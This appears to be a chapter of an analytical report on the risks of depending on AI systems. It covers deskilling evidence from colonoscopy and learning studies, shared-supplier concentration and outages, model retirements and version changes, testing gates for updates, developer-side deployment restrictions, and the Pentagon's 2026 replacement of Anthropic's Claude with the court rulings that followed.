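The most discussed evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

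Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If it reflects a real loss of skill, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

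Other things changed besides the doctors' habits. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline in detection after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried.

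Budzyń and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain by a loss of skill alone. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the tool could not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or something about the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials made AI look better than it was by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before. It describes the field evidence for skill loss as a single contested study plus small or correlational findings. *Brainrot* (2026) takes the result as showing a substantial loss of ability and mentions random assignment,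 but randomisation only decided who got AI after the tool arrived and did not cover the comparison between the two periods.

Most other studies have not found the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

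| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the study was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary practice over many months could have hidden some decline.

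*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

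Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skill may dip while they are using AI for other patients and recover once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to an office planning for outages, because an outage interrupts people who relied on the tool the day before and have no time to get back into practice. But the Japanese study also examined doctors while AI was in use nearby and found no such dip, so the question remains open.

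### Learning with AI, and keeping a fallback in practice

There is somewhat stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers who were new to a task. Those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, and they were not significantly faster. The effect was strongest among those who used the help passively. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a similar finding from schools. Pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once it was gone they scored below classmates who had never used one.

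In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help, so the gap does not prove that the help caused it. More important for an employer, people's results with AI overstated what they could do alone by an average of 0.22 items a minute. The claims office therefore can't judge from its staff's current output how well they would work without AI.

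AI can help people do work they were never trained for. In a trial of almost 1,000 consultants, described in *Brainrot*, those with AI did better on data science tasks. But consultants who can do a task only with AI cannot take over if the AI becomes unavailable.

*Managing the Human Fallback* presents a theoretical model of how much staff skill a firm should preserve. As an AI system improves, it fails less often and leaves staff less of the routine work they learn from. Their skill becomes harder to maintain, though the firm still needs it for cases the system can't handle. Involving a worker more closely reduces output now if the system is faster or more accurate than she is, but it builds ability the firm may need later. The model doesn't show how large this effect is in any real office.

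The capacity needed for practice is easier to work out. Suppose each of the 12 claims staff works by hand one day in 20, processing 22.5 claims that day instead of the 82.5 possible with the system. This takes an average of 36 claims a day from the office's spare capacity of 90, and the office can suspend practice while it clears a backlog. In return, new staff learn to process a claim, and the office regularly measures how many claims people can handle by hand and how many mistakes they make. An insurer that decides this takes too much capacity should at least stop counting those people as its fallback.

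### Suppliers that many organisations share

Some fallbacks depend on the same companies as the system they are meant to replace. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models they examined (90.1%) back to 161 original models. People made the later models by further training, sometimes in chains of up to 40 steps.

This figure looks more dramatic than it is because of how Ma and colleagues collected the models. They started with 2,975 models that applications used directly, then added every model they could find that was developed from one of these, or that one of these was developed from. More than 97% of the collection was added this way, so the share with a common origin was bound to be high. The collection also covers only Hugging Face, where people share models that others can copy. A copy keeps running if its original disappears, so this kind of common origin spreads flaws and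 security weaknesses but not outages. By contrast, thousands of products that send requests to one developer's API can all stop at once.

Financial regulators have looked at this second danger more closely than most, because banks that fail together can harm the whole economy. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, reported on how authorities track AI. The FSB (2025) found that monitoring was still at an early stage and named three things to watch: criticality, concentration and substitutability. Criticality is roughly what stops if a system fails, and substitutability is roughly how long it takes to replace. Concentration depends on how many banks use the same supplier, which a single bank can't see. Authorities also find it hard to see, which the FSB blamed on limited data and a lack of transparency.

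*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, November 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that mattered most. The 53% figure doesn't show how many firms rely on the same suppliers, since the AI could come from three suppliers or three hundred. A European Central Bank paper from the same month warned that reliance on a small group of providers could spread risks even among institutions that use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, a bank that uses AI to score loans and a fund that uses it to pick shares may both depend on the same model.

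So far the response is mostly advice. Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, reported in November that the FSB had issued a list of practices for financial firms to consider. In the version the FSB (2026) published for comment in June, the last two practices covered cyber, technology and supplier risks, and the FSB stressed that it did not intend to set an international standard. A firm can do a lot with such a list, but it can't reduce the industry's reliance on a few providers alone. If every bank moves from the largest provider to the second largest, they will still all depend on the same company.

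### Outages that hit several services at once

In a letter to finance ministers in August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to plan for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). His main worry was cyberattacks, but an ordinary technical fault can have the same effect. On 18 November 2025, a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude, which come from rival companies.

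The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all gone down on the same day for the same reason, and pointed to their shared cloud infrastructure. A business newsletter is weak evidence for a technical cause, so a deployer should check the developers' incident reports before basing a plan on this case.

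A deployer that pays for a second supplier could get far less protection than it expects if both suppliers rely on the same component. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from one cloud company that both use, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Before signing, the deployer should ask both suppliers which cloud companies, regions and network services they rely on, and whether they have ever failed on the same day.

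A shared outage also undermines backup plans that would work if only one office were affected. The claims office may plan to hire temporary staff or send its overflow to an outside firm. But if the same failure has stopped forty other insurers, they will all be calling the same staffing agencies, and the outside firm may be unable to help because it uses the same model.

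## Coping when the supplier changes or retires the model

Software installed on an office's own computers usually stays the same until somebody updates it, and the office can often keep an old version for years. A model behind an API runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can change its behaviour while keeping its name. Requests for the model fail after its *retirement*, the date on which the developer stops serving it. An assessment from March may therefore describe a system that no longer exists by October. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

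### Changes under the same name

Some changes are accidents. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on three faults that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse in August 2025, although the API had not changed. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into answers. The paper also cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. A person could have deleted the marks, but a product that ran the answer directly would have failed.

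Repairs to a model can also make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a fault that weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing the models, and advised customers who use images to run their tests again. An integrator that tested the models with scanned letters on release day would have measured the faulty version.

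Integrators can avoid some changes by *version pinning*, which means requesting a fixed version of a model, called a *snapshot*, instead of a general name that the developer reassigns to newer snapshots. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed the model behind it in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for finished products. With a pinned snapshot, planned upgrades take effect only when the integrator requests them. Pinning doesn't protect against faults in the machines and software that run the model, such as Anthropic's routing errors.

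A model's name can also remain in use after the model has been retired. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Products built on the old model kept working, but with a model their makers might never have tested. Google Cloud says that requests for retired models on its service typically return an error. An error interrupts the work, but somebody is likely to notice it. Rerouting is more convenient for a tool that suggests advertising slogans, but an error is safer for one that affects decisions about people, provided staff have another way to do the work.

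### Retirement notices

Developers usually announce a retirement in advance. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but a preview model may get only two weeks. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it gives no reason in its list of retirements for not giving six.

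OpenAI emails notice of a model's retirement to the customers using it. For the housing office's summariser, that customer is the integrator, so the office learns of the retirement only if the integrator tells it. Even the integrator may miss the email. Kim found that some notices had gone to a contractor's account, and that several programmers had learned of a retirement from an error message. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so an integrator can have a program check them every week and raise an alarm.

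Notices can also be wrong or unclear. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, programmers discussed an April 2026 email that announced dozens of retirements. The email wrongly included a model that many products use to search documents, and it listed "gpt-4-turbo" without the snapshot behind that name. Dates can also depend on where the integrator buys access. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's forum, describes one Google page that gave no shutdown date for the model and another that gave 20 October 2026.

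The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, but by mid-November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. An integrator that had promptly tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but OpenAI had released two newer Sol models in September.

### Kim's study of code changes

Hyungjin Lukas Kim, of Myongji University in Seoul, studied what programmers do when a supplier retires a model. GitHub stores each saved change to a project as a *commit*, with a short message describing it. Kim searched these messages for the names of retired models and services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with words such as "migrate" and "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those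 concerned a model or service that had already been shut down.

Keyword searches return false matches, so two people independently labelled 300 of the results. They agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated a list of available models or mentioned the model's name for another reason. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw data overstated how often programmers switched in time. In that data, 72% of changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. When Kim corrected for the false matches, the share of changes made after shutdown rose to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

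In the summary, Kim says these late changes came after the application had started failing, which goes further than the evidence. Among genuine changes after shutdown, the labellers classed 40% as repairs to something in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all migrations were late repairs, which is still a lot given that shutdown dates are published. Some programmers may have left a fault out of the message, while others had probably stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up the code later.

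In 8% of genuine migrations, the program had hidden the error, for instance by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One application that identified dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A summariser could similarly hide a failure by showing an old summary whenever the model did not respond. Integrators should show users such errors and alert whoever maintains the product.

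Longer notice went with fewer late changes. The table gives Kim's shares before the correction for false matches.

| Notice | What retired | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | Five Anthropic models | 79% to 97% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% |
| 179–234 days | Models in five OpenAI retirements | 59% to 97% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

Kim estimates that giving about 2.7 times as much notice cuts the odds of a late change (the ratio of late changes to punctual ones) by roughly three quarters. The corrected figure for Anthropic is 89% late, or odds of about 8 to 1. On Kim's estimate, tripling the notice from 60 to 180 days would reduce those odds to 1.8 to 1, or about 64% late.

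Much of the pattern, however, depends on the Assistants API, a set of functions for building chat assistants. Without it, the simple average falls only from 87% for the five shortest notices to 77% for the five of about six months or more. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting part of the program, which Kim points out may itself have encouraged people to plan. Longer notice probably helps, but a year's notice for an ordinary model might not work as well. Short notices did produce a rush of fixes. In the week after three of the Anthropic shutdowns, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical earlier week, compared with about twice as many after the Assistants API closed.

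In 94% of migrations, programmers had to edit the program's code, not just a settings file. Kim infers that the model's name was written into the code. The effort depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
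| Searches documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 changes. Lines of code also don't measure testing, which may take far longer than typing in a new name. Many programmers may have done little testing, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests.

Few programmers left their supplier after it retired their model. Of the 2,236 changes whose message named the new model, 8% moved to another company and 16% added a second supplier. Applications that already had a software layer for switching between models needed fairly small changes, but their programmers were no more likely to make them on time. Experience did not seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the late share was 73% for both the first retirement and later ones. An integrator's assurance that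 it supports several models is therefore weak evidence that it will be ready. A deployer learns more by asking who watches for retirement dates and how long before the last shutdown the integrator switched models.

Kim could see only public projects whose programmers described a change and named the old model. Applications that nobody repaired are missing, so the results may be too favourable. But many public projects are hobbies, and a company with paying customers may respond faster. Projects that more GitHub users had marked as favourites were no more punctual than others, but this measure does not show whether anyone pays for a product or depends on it.

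### The retirement of 23 October 2026

The largest retirement that Kim lists had not yet happened when the study ended. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model names, six of them for fine-tuned models.

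The shutdown went ahead on schedule. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported it four days later, and endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software expires, gives the same end date for these models. Batista names no product that failed, but this is weak evidence that none did, because integrators have little reason to publicise failures. If programmers behaved as they did in Kim's sample, about half of the changes would still not have been made by the end of November.

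Customers with fine-tuned models lost the training they had paid for, because it was tied to the retired model. They could fine-tune a newer model, but OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Active customers can't start new training there after 6 January 2027, less than 11 weeks after the model's shutdown. Other customers had already lost that option. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI's page still carried a 2023 statement that fine-tuned models were "not affected", though it applied only to earlier retirements.

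On the forum, one developer asked OpenAI to keep the fine-tuned models that many people had spent a lot of time adjusting. Another threatened to move to Mistral or to open models. OpenAI said the retirement would improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Capacity is also a reasonable argument for retiring models, since machines that serve an old model for a few customers cannot serve a newer one. Google gave that reason in September when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

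Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists more deadlines, including the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, the rerouting of requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 1 December, and the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. Google had said in September, less than three months before the rerouting, that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it shuts down. At that rate, an office that signs a three-year contract for a product should expect the model behind it to change at least twice.

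### A gate for updates

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers test each new model before adopting it. Deployers first write a *production contract*, which states what the model must do and the lowest acceptable result. They then group tests by what could go wrong and score each group separately. If any group scores below its limit, a *compatibility gate* blocks the update until someone has reviewed the problem.

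Suppose the summariser's integrator wants to replace the model and gives the housing office a trial version. The office runs both versions on the same stored files.

| Group | Limit | Old model | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | At least 950 of 1,000 | 960 | 980 | Pass |
| Medical letters | At least 47 of 50 | 49 | 44 | Fail |
| Details from another tenant's file | None in 200 summaries | 0 | 0 | Pass |

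The gate blocks the new model because it misses six medical letters, compared with one for the old model. If the office added up the facts and letters, the new model would look better, with 97.5% correct compared with 96.1%. The integrator might change the standing instructions and try again, or choose a different model.

Setting the limit is difficult. The office could have required 49 of 50 letters, to match the old model's result, but a model that misses 2% of letters in the long run would fail that test 26% of the time by chance. With a limit of 47, the same model would fail only about 2% of the time, but a model that misses 10% of letters would pass 25% of the time. Testing 200 letters and allowing ten misses would bring both kinds of error below 1%. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their own limits by intuition, and they list this choice as an unsolved problem.

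The evidence for the method is thin. It comes from 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times on seven Claude models through the chat website, with the answers checked largely by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks that required a strict format varied more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which may have been an unannounced change or ordinary randomness. The results show that separate groups can reveal faults that an overall score would hide, but not that organisations with such a gate have fewer failures.

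Tests also can't hold back a change that the developer makes under the same model name, because the new behaviour reaches everyone at once. They can only alert the office to a fault after the change, and the office then has to restrict the tool or stop using it until the fault is fixed. When a model is retired, it becomes unavailable even if its replacement fails the tests. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most will have to move to another model by the shutdown date.

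Testing therefore has to begin when the notice arrives. With 60 days' notice, two weeks of testing by the integrator, two by the office and two for corrections would leave 18 days to spare. If the integrator waits a month before telling the office, that margin is gone. The office should also keep its test files somewhere independent of the model's developer. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its tool for running such tests, to close on 30 November 2026.

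### Changes that should reopen a risk assessment

A new model is one of several reasons to review a risk assessment. The office can list the others in the authorisation, along with what each requires.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a repair to the current one | The integrator moves to a newer snapshot | Every group of tests in the gate |
| New data access | The summariser can now read the appeals mailbox | What it can read, change and send; whether a stranger's email could mislead it |
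| New group of users | Trainees who have never worked through a full file | Whether they notice a missing letter |
| New decision | Staff put summaries into decision letters | The whole assessment, because the harm from an omission is now much greater |
| Incident | A missing letter leads to a wrong refusal | Past cases with the same fault; then add the case to the tests |

Each change needs somebody who will notice it. The integrator knows about a new model, the office's administrator about a new connection, and the person who opens accounts about new users. Use of the system's output in a new decision is the easiest change to miss, because staff can start pasting summaries into letters without asking anyone for access or software. A team leader who reads a few outgoing letters each month would probably notice. The office should treat incidents at other customers as changes too, and ask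 the integrator to report them.

The authorisation should also say what happens while the office is checking. After a repair to the model, staff can probably go on using summaries before phone calls. Using the tool for a new kind of decision should wait until the assessment is finished, since nobody depends on that use yet. After a serious incident, the use that caused it should stop, even if the office keeps the tool for other work.

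### The cost of retesting

Retesting everything after every update could take more time than the tool saves. Google released four versions of its Flash model between 19 May and 2 September 2026, about one every five weeks. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that continuous testing is expensive but give no figures.

A rough calculation shows how an office could limit the work. Suppose a full test takes two people two days, or 32 hours, and the model changes 12 times a year. Testing fully each time would take 384 hours. If the office keeps files with correct answers prepared in advance, a program can run them and flag the differences, and a person might need two hours to read those. Twelve short checks and three full tests would then take 120 hours:

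12 × 2 + 3 × 32 = 120.

The office could run the full tests only once a year, after a failed short check, and whenever the tool gets a new purpose. This reduces testing, but a fixed set of files can reveal only the kinds of faults that somebody thought of when choosing them. Adding a few recent cases each month helps, though a person has to prepare the correct answers.

As with checks before a purchase, the integrator can run the tests that are the same for every office once per update and send out the results. Each office then only needs to test the updated model on its own handwritten letters and unusual forms. This works only if the offices receive the results, including the failures, before the change.

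An integrator can also test less often by pinning a snapshot and skipping some versions, but it then waits longer for improvements, and each upgrade brings more changes at once. For a tool that writes meeting notes, a few minutes of testing the new version may be enough. For the summariser, the office could decide in advance how many hours of testing it can do each year, and ask the integrator for no more planned model changes than those hours will cover.

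## Withdrawing or replacing a system that people rely on

When a developer retires a model, it usually sets a date and recommends a replacement. Other withdrawals come with less warning, for example when someone finds a dangerous fault or a government orders a model off the market. If people already depend on the system, whoever decides whether to withdraw it has to weigh the harm of removing it against the harm of leaving it on.

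### Restrictions short of a shutdown

A developer can often restrict a model without switching it off for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for doing this when a released model proves more dangerous than its developer thought. It adapts methods that computer security teams use against intruders. The table lists its five kinds of restriction and the likely effect of each on the housing office's summariser.

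| Restriction | What the developer can do | What caseworkers might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some accounts, or admit only those on an approved list | Nothing, if their supplier is on the list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Delays on busy mornings |
| Capabilities | Shorten the text the model can take in, filter its answers, or limit how far it can act alone | Long files fail or lose pages |
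| Uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, or offer a narrower model | No summaries for appeals |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, and earlier versions if they may share the fault | No summaries at all |

A partial restriction can do much less damage than a full one. The 12 people in the insurer's claims office process 990 claims a day with their AI system and 270 by hand. If the developer halves the number of requests the office may send, six people can keep using the system while six work by hand, and the office processes 630 claims a day (495 + 135). Since 900 claims arrive each day, the backlog grows by 270 a day, compared with 630 in a full outage. If full access returns after three days, the backlog takes nine days to clear, compared with 21 after a full outage of the same length.

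Whether a cap also reduces the danger depends on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest caps to slow the production of misinformation, and filters for dangerous biological designs. A cap would do little against dangerous biological designs because one answer could be enough to cause harm.

Restrictions can also introduce new faults. If the developer reduces how much text a model can take in, longer requests stop working. A summariser that then drops the last forty pages of a file is more dangerous than one that shows an error, because a medical letter may be on one of those pages. The integrator should test each restriction on its product in advance.

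### Four phases and a fallback for critical customers

The proposal divides the developer's work into four phases. In *preparation*, the developer lists what could go wrong, decides what will trigger a restriction and who may order it, and agrees on fallbacks with its customers. In *monitoring*, it tests the system repeatedly and tracks user reports, news and signs of misuse, and people separate real incidents from false alarms.

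During *execution*, the developer contains the problem and then tries to fix its cause. For example, if someone is using a model to design a pathogen, the developer might block the account and then retrain the model to refuse such requests. It also alerts the authorities and customers. During *recovery*, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it. It then works out why its earlier checks missed the problem, and may compensate customers.

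O'Brien and colleagues want developers to identify their safety-critical customers in advance and contact them first. An emergency service might keep its access through an approved list, return to an earlier model, or switch to ordinary software or human operators. Contracts should require such a fallback. Even customers on the approved list need another option, because in one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios attackers could break into approved accounts, so the developer has to cut off everyone. They add that limiting the model's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

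Another invented scenario shows how hard it is to set a trigger. A model begins to give answers unrelated to the questions, at a rate of 15% in the first hour and 30% by the end of the second. Users see only one in ten of these answers because the rest go to other software. The developer has set an automatic limit that cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Even if users mark every bad answer they see, they mark only 1.5% of all answers in the first hour (15% × 10%), so the limit doesn't take effect until the fault rate reaches 30%. A developer that relies on complaints therefore has to account for the bad answers that users never see.

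In the same scenario, the chief executive is asleep when the security team decides that the whole model must be withdrawn. The team's leader shuts it down under a written plan that allows this. Without the plan, the team might have waited until morning.

Even with a plan, developers have reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model. A shutdown can break customers' products and lead those customers to switch to a competitor, and a contract that guarantees a minimum amount of service pressures the developer to restore the model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such contracts make exceptions for dangerous incidents. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models built into many other products.

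The proposal is a useful checklist, but its scenarios are hypothetical and do not show that the method works. It also focuses on catastrophic risks and on developers withdrawing their own models. In the largest replacement of 2026, the customer made the decision because of a disagreement over terms.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Its AI model, Claude, had reached the military's classified networks through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings.

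The two sides disagreed about how the military could use the model. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to remove two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon would not accept limits from a supplier beyond those in the law. Information Age reported that it also said it had no interest in using AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never objected to particular military operations, but that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that neither limit affected current operations.

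If both sides described their intentions accurately, they disagreed about very little that the military was then doing. But intentions can change, and the dispute was about who would then decide how the military could use the system. It was reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a supplier could veto its decisions, and for Anthropic to want more than a statement of the Pentagon's current plans.

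In mid-February, an official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). The Pentagon made the designation formal in March. According to DW, contractors had to stop using Claude for military work but could keep using it for other projects.

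Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had warned Hegseth about the dependence. He described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they might depend on one software provider with no alternative. In September he told reporters that relying solely on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said the model might have fallen behind its competitors, leaving soldiers with a worse tool. His remarks appear in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

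The military did not stop using Claude immediately. Sources said the Pentagon had used it in operations in Iran after the order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). The phase-out period allowed for continued use. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Parts of the military with less to undo could act sooner. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

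In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported in July that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them all by 1 September. Contractors with no record of where they used Claude would have had to spend part of that time finding out.

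The work was slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers had to disconnect each integration separately and every replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so an analyst who had learned when to distrust Claude had to learn this again for its successor.

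On 10 September Michael said that about 90% had "transitioned" and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. He did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or work, and the last 10% may have been the hardest to move. He also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier, but the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven in late September. The two accounts could both be partly right if most of Maven's users had switched while some functions still relied on Claude. Outsiders cannot check this because the system is classified.

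The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's story, says the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August and was about two months late because Claude was in several systems, although the BBC's report came only about five weeks after that deadline. Whatever the exact delay, replacing Claude took more than seven months, even though the president ordered it.

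Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the replacement had not affected operations. He listed the new suppliers as xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both statements may be true, but neither man published any measurements. Michael was defending his own department's decision, and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch between models.

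One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of agents and other features on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of replacing Claude. A fair comparison would give analysts the same tasks with the old and new models and count the errors and hours. The Pentagon could have run one at any time before it switched Claude off.

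### The court rulings on Anthropic

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair process beforehand. She ordered the Pentagon to remove the designation, according to news reports quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

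On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Both courts could rule because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws.

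In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to a later article by Vincent (2026), they argue in their brief that the ruling threatens every defence contractor. They call the Pentagon's stated reason a pretext because it announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

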